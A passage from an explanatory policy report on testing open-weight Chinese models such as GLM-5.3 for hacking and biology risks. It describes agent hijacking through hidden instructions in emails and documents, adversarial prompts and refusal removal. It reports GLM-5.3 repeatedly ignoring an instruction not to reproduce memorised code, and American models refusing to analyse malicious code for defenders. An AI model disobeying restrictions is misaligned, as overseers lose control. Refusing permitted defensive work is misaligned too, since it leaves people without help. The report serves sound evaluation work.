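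The testers changed three settings for how their software handled the model's reasoning from one turn to the next. GLM-5.3 then called the scoring tool 181 times instead of 19, and its average score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 improved only to 3.37 under the new settings. Claude Opus 4.8, which the institute used for comparison, scored 5.22. GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold with no change to its weights, and the institute could not determine how much each setting contributed.

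This mistake was easier to notice because others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking and an older model from the same company had done better. Reproducing a developer's published scores, a common check, might not have caught it, because a model can answer a single exam question well through software that fails when a task takes hundreds of turns. CAISI used this check to make sure that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly, reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

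Testers have fewer published scores in biology to compare with their own, so a similar error could more easily be mistaken for a reassuring result. A tester who gets a low score for a new model should therefore read the records and run a positive control, such as an older model with a known score, through the same software.

Outside tests can overstate an ability too. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source code. Pogorelec reports that the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this, because the code is already in the weights. A protocol test with inserted errors has the same weakness if the model has memorised the original protocol. The score would then exaggerate how well the model could diagnose an unfamiliar problem, although an attacker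 who wanted to follow a published method might need only what the model remembers.

### Testing and policy in China

For its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models on finding errors in biological protocols and on hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Thirteen of the models had public weights, and 8 of those were Chinese. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in its yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It said that any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling.

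This is a more direct statement about dangerous biology than any in the government evaluations in the table. It is out of date, because testing ended on 10 July 2025, before the release of all five models. The laboratory's rules call for stronger protections and controlled deployment in the yellow zone, but nobody could impose these on the 13 models that people had already downloaded.

CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tests more models but discloses less about them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes results CAICT released in July 2025 for 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Most of the detailed results it has reported are anonymous. For example, CAICT wrote that adversarial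 prompts had raised one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%. Because CAICT did not name the model, this information is useful to the company that made it but not to the company's customers.

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July and promised to publicise the results. The tests ChinAI highlights cover coding models, smartphones, AI agents and development platforms, but not biology. ChinAI also summarises an interview in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government promptly.

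Webster argues that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness with control over these models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries must encourage open source, which many people took as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster notes that Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech. Because the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That doesn't mean anyone had tested these models for dangerous biology, since officials can tolerate a risk that nobody has measured.

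Beijing has several reasons to allow the releases. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors and talent to start-ups, and undercut American companies' prices. Chinese developers are also short of chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model, and people who download the weights run the models on their own computers. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might prompt a crackdown, but he doubts that fear of political dissent would, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people.

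Biological risk might also change the Chinese government's mind about open releases, since an epidemic would threaten China as much as any other country. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, who expects that China may find open models too dangerous to release as their cyber and biosecurity risks approach those of leading closed models.

### The developers' case

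Z.ai argues that defenders need open models because attackers will have powerful tools anyway. When it launched GLM-5.3, it wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The strongest support is that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code from the break-in.

Researchers have a similar complaint. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that academics studying offensive hacking find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those studying defence. The computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors from getting comparable models elsewhere. Demand for open models is considerable. In August, seven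 of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall.

Publishing weights also makes independent testing easier. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Irregular could test the same version of GLM-5.3 that everyone else was downloading. With a closed model, the developer decides who may test it with its safeguards off. Z.ai's notes on its benchmarks are detailed enough for others to repeat or dispute its scores.

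Some of the critics are Z.ai's competitors. Anthropic sells closed models, so its conclusion that GLM-5.3 lacked "meaningful safeguards" suits its business. Fasano and colleagues do acknowledge that the model can help defenders. Their finding about the model's abilities is credible because CAISI and the Japanese institute, which don't sell AI models, reached similar conclusions.

These are good reasons to publish models that are safe enough, but they don't show that a particular model is safe enough. Most of these reasons also concern hacking. A developer would lose very little by giving independent testers the weights a few weeks before the public, because defenders and researchers could still get the model soon afterwards.

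### What testing after release can achieve

The Japanese institute suggests that companies use its results to help decide which software to repair first. When a new model exploits a particular flaw in a test, a company would confirm from the test records which weakness the model used, then check whether it runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether it has installed the fix. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better priorities, and it warns companies not to postpone a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

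In biology, a similar warning could help DNA suppliers decide which kinds of orders to examine more closely, or help health agencies decide which diseases to watch for, but neither could fix the weakness by installing an update.

**Guiding hosts and buyers.** Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can add filters after a bad test result. Buyers can also use test results to judge their own risks. CAISI tried 31 public methods of hijacking an AI agent through instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. After GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored an instruction not to reproduce memorised code, Irregular advised companies to test how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom.

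Download figures can help evaluators decide which models to test first. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had been downloaded from Hugging Face a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Few downloads make widespread casual misuse less likely, but they don't protect against a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

**Informing the next release.** On 17 July, four weeks before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had never refused to help develop a working software attack. GLM-5.3 then refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks. Z.ai may regard this as a useful feature for defenders rather than a flaw. Either way, the published finding had no visible effect on the next model's behaviour. A government could give such findings more influence by making acceptable test results a condition of buying the model or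 hosting it for public services.

Outside evaluations can't bring the weights back. By the time CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, the model had been available for 23 days, and other developers had already posted compressed versions that run on cheaper machines. A reassuring result wouldn't have justified the release, because Z.ai couldn't have relied on it when deciding to release the model.

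The obvious time to improve testing is the period of hosted access before the weights are published. CAISI finished a broad assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the weights' release. If a developer gave an evaluator the weights at the start of a four-week hosted period, the evaluator could probably finish question-based biology tests before publication, including tests with the model's refusals removed.

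A Chinese developer might not want to give unreleased weights to an American agency, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory already tests models on biological protocols and could test them in China. The result would be useful to others only if the laboratory published it with the model's name and the developer announced beforehand what score would stop the release.
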